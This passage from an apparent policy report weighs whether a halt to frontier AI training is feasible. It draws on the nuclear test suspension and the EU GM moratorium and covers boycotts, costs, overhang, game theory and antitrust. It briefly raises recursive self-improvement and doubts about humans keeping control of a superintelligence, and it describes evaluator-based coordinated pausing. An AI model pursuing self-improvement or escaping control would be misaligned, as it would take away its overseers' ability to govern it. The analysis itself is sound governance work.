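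Researchers disagree about how much supermarkets contributed to the EU moratorium itself. Schurman, in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, treats the structure of the food industry as a primary reason the movement succeeded in Western Europe. Harrison gives supermarkets a smaller role because the national bans came first. Supermarkets still made the ministers' declaration of June 1999 much easier, because the big chains were already removing GM ingredients and blocking new approvals took away nothing that shoppers would miss.

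Campaigners against nuclear tests could not use a consumer boycott, because governments were the only customers for the bombs. Japanese shoppers did stop buying tuna in 1954, but this hurt fishing crews and fishmongers.

### QuitGPT

QuitGPT, the largest consumer boycott of an AI company so far, began in late January 2026, when a few dozen left-leaning activists in their teens and twenties asked people to cancel ChatGPT. They objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a fund supporting Trump, and that the US immigration service used a ChatGPT-based tool to screen job applicants. By 12 February more than 17,000 people had signed up on the campaign's website (Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*).

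At the end of February the US Defense Department broke with Anthropic, which had asked for guarantees that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI took over the work within hours. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% the next day, according to Sensor Tower data in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026), though that percentage is hard to interpret without the number of uninstalls on an ordinary day. In early March QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million supporters, compared with ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explains that the 2.5 million combined people who had cancelled, people who had promised to stop and people who had shared the news on social media.

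The boycotters mostly did not give up AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store that weekend, and that downloads of Claude rose at ChatGPT's expense. QuitGPT had itself suggested switching to Claude or Google's Gemini, according to Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* (2026). Its organisers think successful boycotts are "narrow and easy", according to the allied campaign Resist and Unsubscribe. Leaving ChatGPT was easy because Claude was just as good a chatbot. Because users can switch so easily, this kind of boycott cannot stop frontier AI training, though the organisers were not trying to do that.

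### Schools, armies and businesses

Large institutions are closer to Tesco's position. New York City's schools have adopted a one-year moratorium on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other material) for many elementary and middle-school pupils. On 3 November Google announced that it would turn off its AI tools for school systems unless administrators turned them on, according to Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026).

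The schools are also finding AI hard to separate from other software. Google counts its search engine among the tools it will turn off. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who wants a two-year pause, logged in to her children's school accounts and found that pupils could still reach Gemini from tablets and phones. Adults have the same difficulty. *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026), a marketing agency's guide published by KESQ, acknowledges that AI now runs inside search engines, email, banking and maps. Iceland solved this problem for soya by paying for separate supply and audits. Buyers have no comparable system for finding out which AI model runs inside a product or when its developer trained it.

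When the Defense Department broke with Anthropic, a very large buyer refused the product, and the money went to OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue still grew 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Ordinary businesses have more reason to keep buying AI than Tesco had to keep buying GM soya. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from Claude Code, a tool that writes software, and a company that gave it up would expect to fall behind competitors that kept it. The company would lose less by keeping the model it already uses and refusing newer ones. This would be the nearest equivalent to buying conventional soya, but the developer would still be paid and could spend the money on training its next model, whereas the money Tesco spent on conventional soya mostly went to businesses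 other than the developers of GM crops.

### Harrison's three reasons, three years later

Harrison argued in 2023 that consumer campaigns were unlikely to stop AI development because the companies were not working for near-term profit, people used AI for too many different things to organise a boycott, and many of the best models were free.

Profit matters more than it did, because OpenAI and Anthropic now have sales that a boycott could reduce. OpenAI had little income in 2022, when it lost $540 million. In October 2026 it told investors that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year, according to a source quoted in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of $567 million in the third. But both companies still spend in expectation of much larger sales later. Anthropic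 has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is roughly 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

AI's uses are even more varied than in 2023, so Harrison is still right about the general public. But the companies' income is more concentrated than the uses, so a campaign could target paying business customers, especially those buying coding tools, and ignore most people who use chatbots for everyday tasks such as finding recipes.

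Free access still protects the companies from a boycott. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and OpenAI saves the cost of answering those who leave. Free users have become worth more since OpenAI began showing some of them advertisements in early 2026, and large user numbers impress investors. But losing a million free users would hurt OpenAI far less than losing a few big corporate accounts.

### What a refusal would cost OpenAI

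The size of the effect depends on how much the refusing buyers spend and how much of that spending moves to a rival. The rows below use OpenAI's revenue of $50 billion a year as the base. The first two assume every QuitGPT supporter paid for the $20-a-month subscription and cancelled it, which greatly overstates the loss. The third assumes OpenAI would have been paid the full $200 million for its Pentagon contract within one year. The fourth is an invented case in which businesses that provide a fifth of OpenAI's revenue refuse to buy from it.

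| Buyers who refuse | Yearly income lost | Share of $50 billion | Left after nine-tenths moves to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 people on QuitGPT's website | $4 million | 0.008% | $0.4 million |
| All 2.5 million that QuitGPT claimed | $600 million | 1.2% | $60 million |
| The Pentagon | $200 million | 0.4% | $20 million |
| Businesses supplying a fifth of income | $10 billion | 20% | $1 billion |

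The last column is the money that frontier AI companies would lose as a group. If Google and Anthropic picked up nine-tenths of the spending that business customers withdrew from OpenAI, a $10 billion loss for OpenAI would cost the industry only $1 billion. That is less than 1% of the about $118 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic alone earn at recent rates. Google and Anthropic could then spend their extra income on training.

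Losing even the whole $10 billion probably wouldn't stop OpenAI from training. The company was telling investors to expect revenue of $70 billion a year by the end of December, so the loss would equal half the growth it forecast for the last months of 2026. OpenAI might delay a data centre or raise prices. A lasting loss of that size would do more harm by making investors doubt the forecasts, since OpenAI needs their money for its next round of computing.

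A refusal would work as the supermarkets' did only if buyers left every frontier developer at once. The nine-tenths figure is a guess, but the QuitGPT and Pentagon cases both suggest that most of the money moves to another developer. Supermarkets could switch to products that did not depend on GM seed, but businesses that want the best coding assistant can only switch to another frontier model.

### Insurers

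Insurers can make a technology more expensive to use without winning a public debate about it. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude claims over generative AI. A hospital or law firm whose policy included such a clause would have to pay for a chatbot's mistakes itself, and might decide not to use one.

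This would first reduce sales in cautious professions, which are only part of the market. It would not directly affect training, because a developer can train a model before any customer has to insure its use. Nuclear power is also a discouraging precedent for campaigners. In the 1950s private insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the industry's liability and had the government cover much of the rest. A government that wants to stay ahead of China could do the same for AI.

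### Anthropic's share listing

Investors showed no sign of refusing on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to list its shares. It sold them at $83, above its proposed range, and they ended the day at $97.17. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and a private sale to suppliers and partners such as Nvidia and Microsoft added $26 billion. *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) observed that the company went ahead despite growing public hostility to AI and the prospect of regulation by a Democratic Congress.

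Campaigners will find these shareholders harder to use than Monsanto's. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, so outside shareholders cannot force a change of policy. Many of them will be funds that copy a stock-market index automatically and do not choose which companies to hold. These funds may buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to an estimate in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic also has little need to please investors soon. At the end of September, before the listing, it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and had $69.8 billion of commitments due within 12 months.

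Shareholders could still sell, and a low share price would make it harder to raise money and to pay staff in shares. Some prospective buyers lowered their valuations before the listing, from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.1 trillion and $1.3 trillion in November, but they were worried about the company's finances and a falling stock market. The Nasdaq had dropped more than 11% since early October as investors asked whether AI would ever repay what companies were spending on it, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A crash might slow frontier training more than any boycott, but it would count as a win for a campaign only if public pressure had helped to cause it, as European protests helped to bring down Monsanto's shares.

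Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he said the company wanted stronger safeguards first, and he did not cite pressure from customers or shareholders. The founders' control of the votes protects them both from investors who dislike AI and from investors who dislike delays.

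### Grade: missing

As of December 2026, AI does not meet this condition for any of the four forms of halt. Buyers can easily punish one company, as QuitGPT did for a few weeks, but their money goes to competitors that train the same kind of models. School systems can refuse AI without losing much, but they don't buy enough to hurt the sellers. The businesses that buy the most would lose by refusing, and investors are still eager to pay for more training.

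The grade could rise if several large business customers agreed to buy only from developers that had suspended frontier training, and outside auditors certified which ones had. Buyers would then have an alternative, as Tesco had with conventional soya. This would require at least one leading developer to stop first.

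## Condition four: a low cost of stopping

Governments and companies accept a halt more readily when they lose little by it. The cost has four parts:

- benefits forgone: what people would have gained from the work during the halt
- investment stranded: money already spent or promised on things that lose their purpose
- position lost to rivals: the military or commercial advantage that others gain in the meantime
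- difficulty of restarting: skilled people who leave, and any harm that follows when the work resumes in a rush

Who pays also matters, because a loss spread over millions of people who never notice it causes less resistance than the same sum taken from a few companies.

### What the test suspension cost the United States

The United States exploded 77 nuclear devices in 1958, more than in the previous three years combined, so its weapons scientists began the suspension with a large stock of results to study. The government kept its two design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, open, so very little of its investment was wasted. Eisenhower also let them continue experiments that released only as much nuclear energy as a few pounds of TNT, to check whether warheads could go off by accident.

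If testing resumed, it could also be done underground, with little fallout to alarm the public. In September 1957 scientists had exploded a small device in a tunnel in Nevada, and the rock had trapped the radioactivity.

Officials who wanted to keep testing thought they would lose a lot by stopping. Teller hoped for civilian benefits as well as clean bombs, and in 1958 he proposed blasting a harbour out of the Alaskan coast with nuclear explosives. Strauss and his allies pointed to new designs, such as warheads that could shoot down missiles. They also warned that good scientists would leave laboratories where they could not try out their ideas.

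Bethe's panel partly supported this case by warning about lightweight missile warheads, but a few weeks later Killian's committee judged that the country could accept the losses.

Some of the losses were real. The warhead for the Polaris submarine missile entered service in 1960 with a mechanical safety device that engineers had been unable to test in a nuclear explosion, and they later found that it would probably have made many of the warheads fail. In March 1962 Kennedy told Americans that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for experiments that might never happen, but the laboratories had evidently kept enough people to carry out a record 96 tests that year.

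The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 1963 treaty on condition that the United States kept an active programme of underground tests, well-staffed laboratories and the ability to resume atmospheric testing quickly. With these safeguards, the treaty disrupted the weapons programme much less than a complete ban would have.

### What the GM moratorium cost Europe

In 1999 the EU had more grain than it could easily sell, and it required larger cereal farmers who claimed subsidies to leave a tenth of their land idle. Few of these farmers were asking for crops that would raise output further. Nearly all the EU's commercial GM growers were in Spain, and they kept their roughly 25,000 hectares of GM maize. The moratorium took away nothing that shoppers wanted, as the supermarkets had found.

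The moratorium also did not cover medicine. European regulators went on approving drugs, such as insulin, that are made by genetically modified microbes and cells, under separate rules dating from 1993. Patients had no reason to oppose the campaign against GM crops, and a government could block a new maize without delaying a new drug.

In 2011, Julian Park and colleagues at the University of Reading published the best-known estimate of the cost to farmers. They calculated that European farmers would earn between €443 million and €929 million a year more if they could grow GM maize, soya, cotton, oilseed rape and sugar beet wherever these offered an advantage. Even the higher figure was only about 2% of the more than €40 billion a year the EU was then spending on farm support. The annual loss during the moratorium was probably smaller, because seed companies had fewer GM varieties to sell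 in 1999 than a decade later.

Farmers who had never grown a GM crop did not notice losing this income. Those who did notice were mostly outside Europe, including American maize exporters and seed company shareholders. Some African governments worried that they would lose European customers if they grew GM crops, which is partly why Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a hunger crisis in 2002.

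Some of Europe's losses from the halt came much later. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing crops meant only for European fields. The EU had resumed approvals eight years earlier, but the industry had not recovered. In both precedents, the halt mainly meant giving up possible future gains, and those who decided on it had to write off little that they already owned.

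### The money already committed to AI

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investment in 2026. Amazon accounts for $220 billion of this, Google for up to $205 billion, Microsoft for $170 billion and Meta for up to $145 billion. The total includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but AI data centres and chips explain most of the increase. In the third quarter, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

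Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion in cash left after investment in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short in the same quarter of 2026. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value when they published their results. Some of their shareholders might therefore welcome a halt that applied to every company.

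The two largest specialist AI companies have much smaller but fast-growing sales. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.59 billion in all of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). The table compares Anthropic with OpenAI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion, unaudited | $10 billion, unaudited and from an unnamed source |
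| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Yearly sales at the recent pace | $68 billion | $50 billion |
| Value that investors put on the company | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Value divided by yearly sales | 22 | 25 |

Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) takes Anthropic's results from its share prospectus. Auditors do not normally certify quarterly figures, but a company that misstates them in a prospectus can face lawsuits. OpenAI's results are weaker evidence. The Straits Times reports the revenue and valuation in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and cautions that the two companies have counted revenue differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports the loss from another anonymous account of the same investor presentation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s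 Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales were still running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, unchanged in two months, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

Companies sold about $2.3 billion of GM seed worldwide in 1999. American consumer prices have roughly doubled since then, so this is about $4.6 billion in today's money. Anthropic and OpenAI together sell about $118 billion a year, roughly 25 times as much, not counting Google's or Meta's AI business.

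The ratio shows that AI companies have far more money to resist a halt than the seed companies had, but not that a halt would cost them 25 times as much. Most GM seed sales were in North and South America, where the EU's decision did not apply, so the seed companies lost only a future market in Europe. A halt to AI training would similarly leave current sales in place, at least at first. Revenue also doesn't measure profit, and OpenAI was spending about twice what it earned.

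### What the American economy would lose

Estimates of AI's contribution to American growth range from almost nothing to about half, largely because economists differ in how they treat imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what a country produces. If an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, statisticians add $100 to investment and subtract $100 for imports, so GDP does not change.

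Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, says AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent US growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). Jason Furman, formerly Barack Obama's chief economic adviser, puts it at 0.6 to 0.7 points and estimates that about 75% of data-centre investment goes on imports (IBTimes UK, *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*). The economist Menzie Chinn found that AI-related investment and AI-related imports roughly cancelled out in the third-quarter accounts (Econbrowser, *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised*, 2026).

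The Commerce Department first estimated third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.4%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) later gave 4.3%. At these rates, Furman's and Slok's estimates put AI's share of growth between a seventh and two-fifths.

If AI investment stopped, much of the loss would fall on the Asian countries that make the equipment. The consultancy Capital Economics names Taiwan and Korea, and expects a retreat from AI investment to slow American growth without causing a recession, provided that demand for AI services stays firm (EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026)). A halt to training alone would largely preserve that demand, because customers could keep using existing models.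 A freeze on data centre construction would hurt Americans more directly, because local builders and electricians do the work even when the chips come from abroad.

America's larger exposure is through shares. Companies in the S&P 500 have gained nearly $33 trillion in value since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and most of that gain belongs to companies whose prospects depend on AI, according to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*. Economists often estimate that households cut their annual spending by about three cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. If a halt wiped out a fifth of the gain, or $6.6 trillion, spending would fall by about $200 billion a year, or roughly 0.6% of the American economy. The actual drop could be smaller, because foreigners own some of the shares, or larger if heavily indebted companies went bankrupt. Furman noted that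 falls in the stock market alone have rarely caused recessions.

Even so, a president would find this much harder to accept than European ministers found the loss of GM maize. Tens of millions of Americans have retirement savings in these shares and would know within hours that a halt had made them poorer.

### If existing models stay in use

Campaigners can reply that a halt to training need not destroy much, because Anthropic and OpenAI could keep selling their existing models. The wider stop sought in the joint statement of September 2026 would put the $118 billion of yearly sales at risk and take tools away from hundreds of millions of people.

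A halt limited to training could even ease a shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on capacity it had rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. A company that stopped training could use its own chips to serve paying customers and rent less. OpenAI would have more capacity to redirect. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its $7 billion computing budget on research and training, and the rest on answering users.

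Investors, however, are paying for growth. A mature software company might be worth seven times its yearly sales. At that multiple, Anthropic's current business would be worth about $475 billion, less than a third of the $1.5 trillion at which it went public. The remaining $1 trillion or so does not all depend on new training, because the company could still grow by selling today's models to more customers. IBTimes UK's *AI Has Delivered 'Zero Payoff' Outside Big Tech* (2026) quotes David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, as saying that very little of what businesses do requires frontier models. If he is right, many customers would hardly notice a halt for a year or two.

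The companies' commitments, including Anthropic's $895 billion, are harder to reconcile with a long halt. The International Monetary Fund has counted 14 public deals since 2023 that link large technology companies with weaker AI firms and involve about $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If one company could not pay, its suppliers and lenders would lose money too. OpenAI is the more vulnerable of the two specialist companies because it depends on investors to cover its losses and attracts them by forecasting rapid growth.

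The claim that stopping training is cheap therefore holds for a halt of months, when companies can put spare chips to other uses and investors can expect training to resume, but it becomes much less plausible as the halt lengthens. Anthropic's listing in November offers some evidence of this. In a message published that day, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment" of its systems for as long as safety required, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports, and investors still bid the shares up. They might not have if he had announced a five-year halt to training new models.

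A halt would also make existing models less useful over time. If the Sanders–Casar ban on modifying covered models applied to repairs, developers could not fix weaknesses that criminals learned to exploit. Allowing repairs would reduce this problem, but regulators would then have to decide when a repair became an improvement.

### Cures, weapons and growth

AI companies promise enormous benefits. Amodei has predicted that American growth will rise from about 2% a year to between 10% and 15%, and Elon Musk expects AI to double it to more than 4% in 2027. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), by an Oxford academic in The Korea Times, disputes both forecasts. The sectors where AI could do most, manufacturing and professions such as law and banking, make up about 20% of the American economy. If AI doubled productivity in all of them, total output would rise by 20%, which would add about 1.8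 percentage points to annual growth over ten years.

Even a sceptic's figure can be a very large loss. A fifth of American output is about $6 trillion a year, whereas Park's highest estimate for European farmers was less than €1 billion. But nobody knows how much of the gain depends on models not yet trained. Slok found that revenue per worker and profit margins had stayed broadly flat since 2022 at S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Most businesses may need several years to learn to use existing models, and they could do this during a halt.

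Medical promises are harder to oppose. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that later became curable, presents faster medical research as a main reason for building powerful AI. Campaigners could copy the European treatment of GM medicines by exempting specialised models. Training Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helps drug researchers, took a tiny fraction of the 10²⁵ operations at which the Sanders–Casar pause would begin. An exemption would not satisfy people who expect breakthroughs from general models that can read the whole scientific literature and plan experiments. They would say that patients will die because of a halt, and campaigners could not prove them wrong.

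The military benefits of AI include sorting drone and satellite images, planning operations and finding weaknesses in software. Under a halt to training, the armed forces could keep their existing systems but would give up better ones, above all in hacking, where a more capable model might find flaws in a country's networks before an attacker did. No adviser can say what the next AI model would add to a country's defences as confidently as Killian could tell Eisenhower in 1958 how American warheads compared with Soviet ones. A cautious general will therefore assume that it might add a lot. The loss of security would depend mostly on whether China stopped too.

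### Could a pause end in a sudden jump?

People who oppose a pause often argue that it would only delay progress and then release it all at once. Factories would keep making chips during the halt, and researchers would keep finding more efficient methods. When the halt ended, a company could use both in a single training run and produce a model far beyond the previous best. Engineers and regulators would have had no intermediate models in which to find problems. This is often called a hardware overhang, although it concerns methods as well as hardware.

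If a two-year halt slowed neither chip production nor research, developers could make a jump of roughly 144-fold in compute and efficiency combined when it ended. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute in the largest training runs was growing about four- or fivefold each year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. At the lower growth rate, compute would grow 16-fold over two years (4 × 4) and efficiency ninefold (3 × 3). Developers would be no further ahead than if they had never stopped, but they would have skipped the models in between.

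The jump would be much smaller if investors moved their money elsewhere. Training runs have grown mainly because companies bought more chips. The compute that a fixed budget buys has grown by a factor of only about 1.4 a year, so it doubles in two years. If methods also improved more slowly, by threefold instead of ninefold, the total gain would be about sixfold. AI Impacts expects something like this, arguing that during a long pause, capital and talent would go to other industries and progress in methods would slow dramatically.

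The two moratoria had opposite outcomes. American weapons scientists stayed in their laboratories during the test suspension, kept designing weapons, and carried out a record number of tests the year after it ended. The GM companies lost interest in Europe, and no burst of new crops followed the end of the moratorium. The main difference was whether anyone kept funding the work.

AI companies would probably keep spending, at least during a short halt. If people kept using existing models, cloud companies would keep buying chips to run them, and those chips could train new models as soon as the halt ended. The Sanders–Casar threshold would also leave smaller experiments legal, so researchers could keep improving their methods unless the new department kept lowering it. The halt that costs the industry least is therefore also the one most likely to be followed by a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

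Campaigners can reduce the risk by restricting hardware, but this leaves more investment unused. A data-centre moratorium would stop companies from adding capacity, and a switch to inference-only chips would go further. Krueger argues that such a switch need not severely damage the American economy, but companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips that can also train models, and someone would have to pay to replace them.

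A company that expects to catch up after a halt loses less by stopping, so it is easier to persuade. But if companies do catch up, the public gains less from the halt and faces a new risk from the jump when it ends. A government could limit the jump by lifting the halt in stages, for example by letting the largest permitted training run double every few months, but it would have to resist companies that wanted to use all their chips at once.

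### Grade: partly present

As of December 2026, AI meets this condition only for a joint slowdown of a few months that leaves existing models on sale. The companies would keep their customers and could use the computing capacity this freed, and they would lose little ground to one another if all the leading developers took part.

A three-to-five-year halt to training, the length of the two precedents, would not meet this condition, whether Congress or an international agreement imposed it. The companies would have to break or renegotiate enormous contracts, share prices would probably fall sharply, and governments would give up promised gains in medicine and defence that they have no good way to measure. A national freeze on data centres would also fail the condition, because it would stop the part of the AI boom that employs Americans. Towns that have voted for local bans lose little by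 them, because most of the investment they turn away would not have gone to them. Taking existing models off the market would cost the most.

A stock-market crash could improve the grade for this condition. If investors had already written off the data centres and companies had cancelled their orders, a halt would destroy much less value.

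## Condition five: rivals who also stop

A government or company that stops alone may just give its lead to a rival. A halt meets this condition if each rival would rather everyone stopped than everyone continued, and can see whether the others are complying.

### When trust is enough

Suppose two rivals must each choose between stopping and carrying on. The table ranks the four possible outcomes for either rival, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), in three situations.

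| Outcome for one rival | Trust is enough | Cheating pays | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| It carries on, the other stops | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both carry on | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| It stops, the other carries on | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Where trust is enough, a rival that expects the other to stop does best by stopping too, and it races only because it fears the other will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Where cheating brings an advantage, both rivals still prefer a joint halt to a race, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma. In the "no deal" column, a rival would rather race than stop together, usually because it expects to win. Inspections cannot help there because the rival does not want the agreement they would protect.

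Inspection matters most where a side could gain by cheating. Suppose the numbers measure how much each outcome is worth, not just the order of preference. If the other side discovers the cheating early, it resumes training and the cheater gets 2, the value of a race. Otherwise the cheater gets 4. If p is the probability of early discovery, cheating is worth 4 − 2p on average, which is less than the 3 from an honest halt when p is greater than one half. Inspectors therefore don't have to be perfect, but they have to catch cheating before the cheater benefits from it.

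### How the nuclear powers stopped together

On 31 March 1958 the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, decreed an end to Soviet nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to follow. The decree allowed the Soviet Union to resume testing if they did not. The halt was a small sacrifice at first, because Soviet scientists had just finished a long series of tests, while the Americans were about to begin one in the Pacific. The Americans went ahead, and on 30 September the Soviet Union began testing again.

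Meanwhile the two sides had agreed on something smaller, a scientific study of how to detect tests. Eisenhower proposed it in April, Khrushchev accepted in May, and experts from eight countries met in Geneva on 1 July. They proposed a detection network with land posts about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake zones and up to 1,700 kilometres apart elsewhere. The network would record tremors, sound waves and radio signals, and collect radioactive debris. The experts expected it to recognise about nine in ten earthquakes as natural if they were as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. That would still leave between 20 and 100 doubtful tremors a year, and inspectors might have to visit the sites.

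Eisenhower's offer of 22 August followed directly from this work. It applied only if the Soviet Union did not test, and each yearly renewal depended on progress towards inspection. On 7 November Eisenhower said that two Soviet tests earlier that month had freed the United States from its offer, but that the country would hold off testing for the time being.

The three governments never built the network. In January 1959 the American delegates brought data from their underground tests of the previous October, which showed that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The estimate of the smallest explosion the network could reliably identify rose from about five kilotons to about 20. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity might make its tremors hundreds of times weaker. Soviet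 delegates suspected the Americans of looking for a way out, and they regarded foreign inspectors as spies. By early 1963 Moscow was offering up to three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven.

The 1963 treaty avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. Each side could detect explosions in the air without entering the other's territory. American aircraft had detected the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 by collecting its radioactive dust over the Pacific.

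France did not join the suspension. It exploded its first bomb, of about 70 kilotons, in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960, and three more by April 1961. The other three powers did not resume testing in response, probably because France's few bombs hardly affected the balance between them. However, Moscow listed the French tests among its grievances when it resumed in 1961. A halt can apparently last, at least for a while, even if an outsider who is far behind does not join.

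The nuclear suspension barely met this condition. Washington believed it was ahead and Moscow had recently finished a series of tests, so each could accept a joint stop. Each could also detect the other's large tests. American officials suspected the Soviets of conducting small hidden ones, but nobody has shown that they did.

### Europe stopped alone

The EU could stop approving GM crops without other countries doing the same. GM maize grown in Iowa did not spread to French fields, and officials could turn away unapproved grain at the ports. Europe's trading partners tried to end the halt rather than join it.

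On 13 May 2003, nearly four years after the ministers' declaration, the United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization. Argentina followed a day later. They relied mainly on an agreement that lets countries restrict food and plants to protect health, but requires scientific evidence and forbids undue delay in approvals. A week later President George W. Bush accused European governments of hindering the fight against famine in Africa.

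The complaint had limited force in the short run. The WTO appoints a panel only after the parties have tried to settle, and if the loser refuses to comply, the winner can do no more than impose tariffs. By the time the panel ruled, the EU had resumed approvals. The complaint may have hastened the end of the moratorium, but the EU was already close to adopting the labelling and tracing rules that the five governments had demanded.

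Rivals also stopped in only one of the two precedents, the nuclear test moratorium, and frontier AI training is more like nuclear testing than GM crops. A company can sell a model over the internet no matter where it was trained, and a government that fears a rival's AI gains little safety by giving up its own.

### What the AI companies have offered

Researchers had worked out how developers might stop together before any company head offered to. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out five steps. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the related work. The other developers hear about it and pause too. They all study the danger and add precautions, and work resumes only when the precautions are good enough.

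Company heads have offered nothing as definite. Hassabis and Amodei each said early in 2026 that they would support a pause if their rivals joined it. In June Anthropic called for a worldwide pause, citing the danger of "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs and builds more capable versions of itself. The AI company employees who signed the July petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, addressed it to the US government.

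Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators working permanently inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman and Musk backed the essay, and Altman said OpenAI would match that promise. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treats the replies as new commitments, but the only one an outsider could check was about admitting evaluators, and nobody promised to train less.

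Taken literally, Hassabis's and Amodei's statements mean that they would stop if they trusted the others to stop too. But a conditional offer requires nothing of a company until somebody accepts it, and a company that intended to cheat would make the same offer. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next flagship model is better evidence of willingness to stop because it involves a sacrifice, though a small one. It will do little to bring about a joint halt unless another developer responds, as Eisenhower eventually responded to Moscow.

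Rivals who don't share the fear have no reason to prefer a joint halt. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) points out that the catastrophe predicted in 2023 has not happened and that American unemployment was still only 4.3%. Hahn's *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* takes the warning seriously but calls a pause "structurally unlikely". Opinion inside a company can also differ from its chief executive's. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He wanted researchers to leave the "default path" but did not ask them to stop.

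AI companies can see a little of what their rivals are doing. They know roughly who is buying chips, they hire one another's staff, and they test one another's new models as soon as they are released. But a training run lasting several months could stay secret until the finished model appeared. Permanent evaluators could report such a run while it was happening, if their contracts let them tell anyone outside the company.

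### The law against agreeing to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade in the United States, and courts are especially strict with competitors who agree to limit output. Managers who break the law can go to prison for up to ten years. A joint pause in training would delay new products across the industry, which is close to what the law is meant to prevent.

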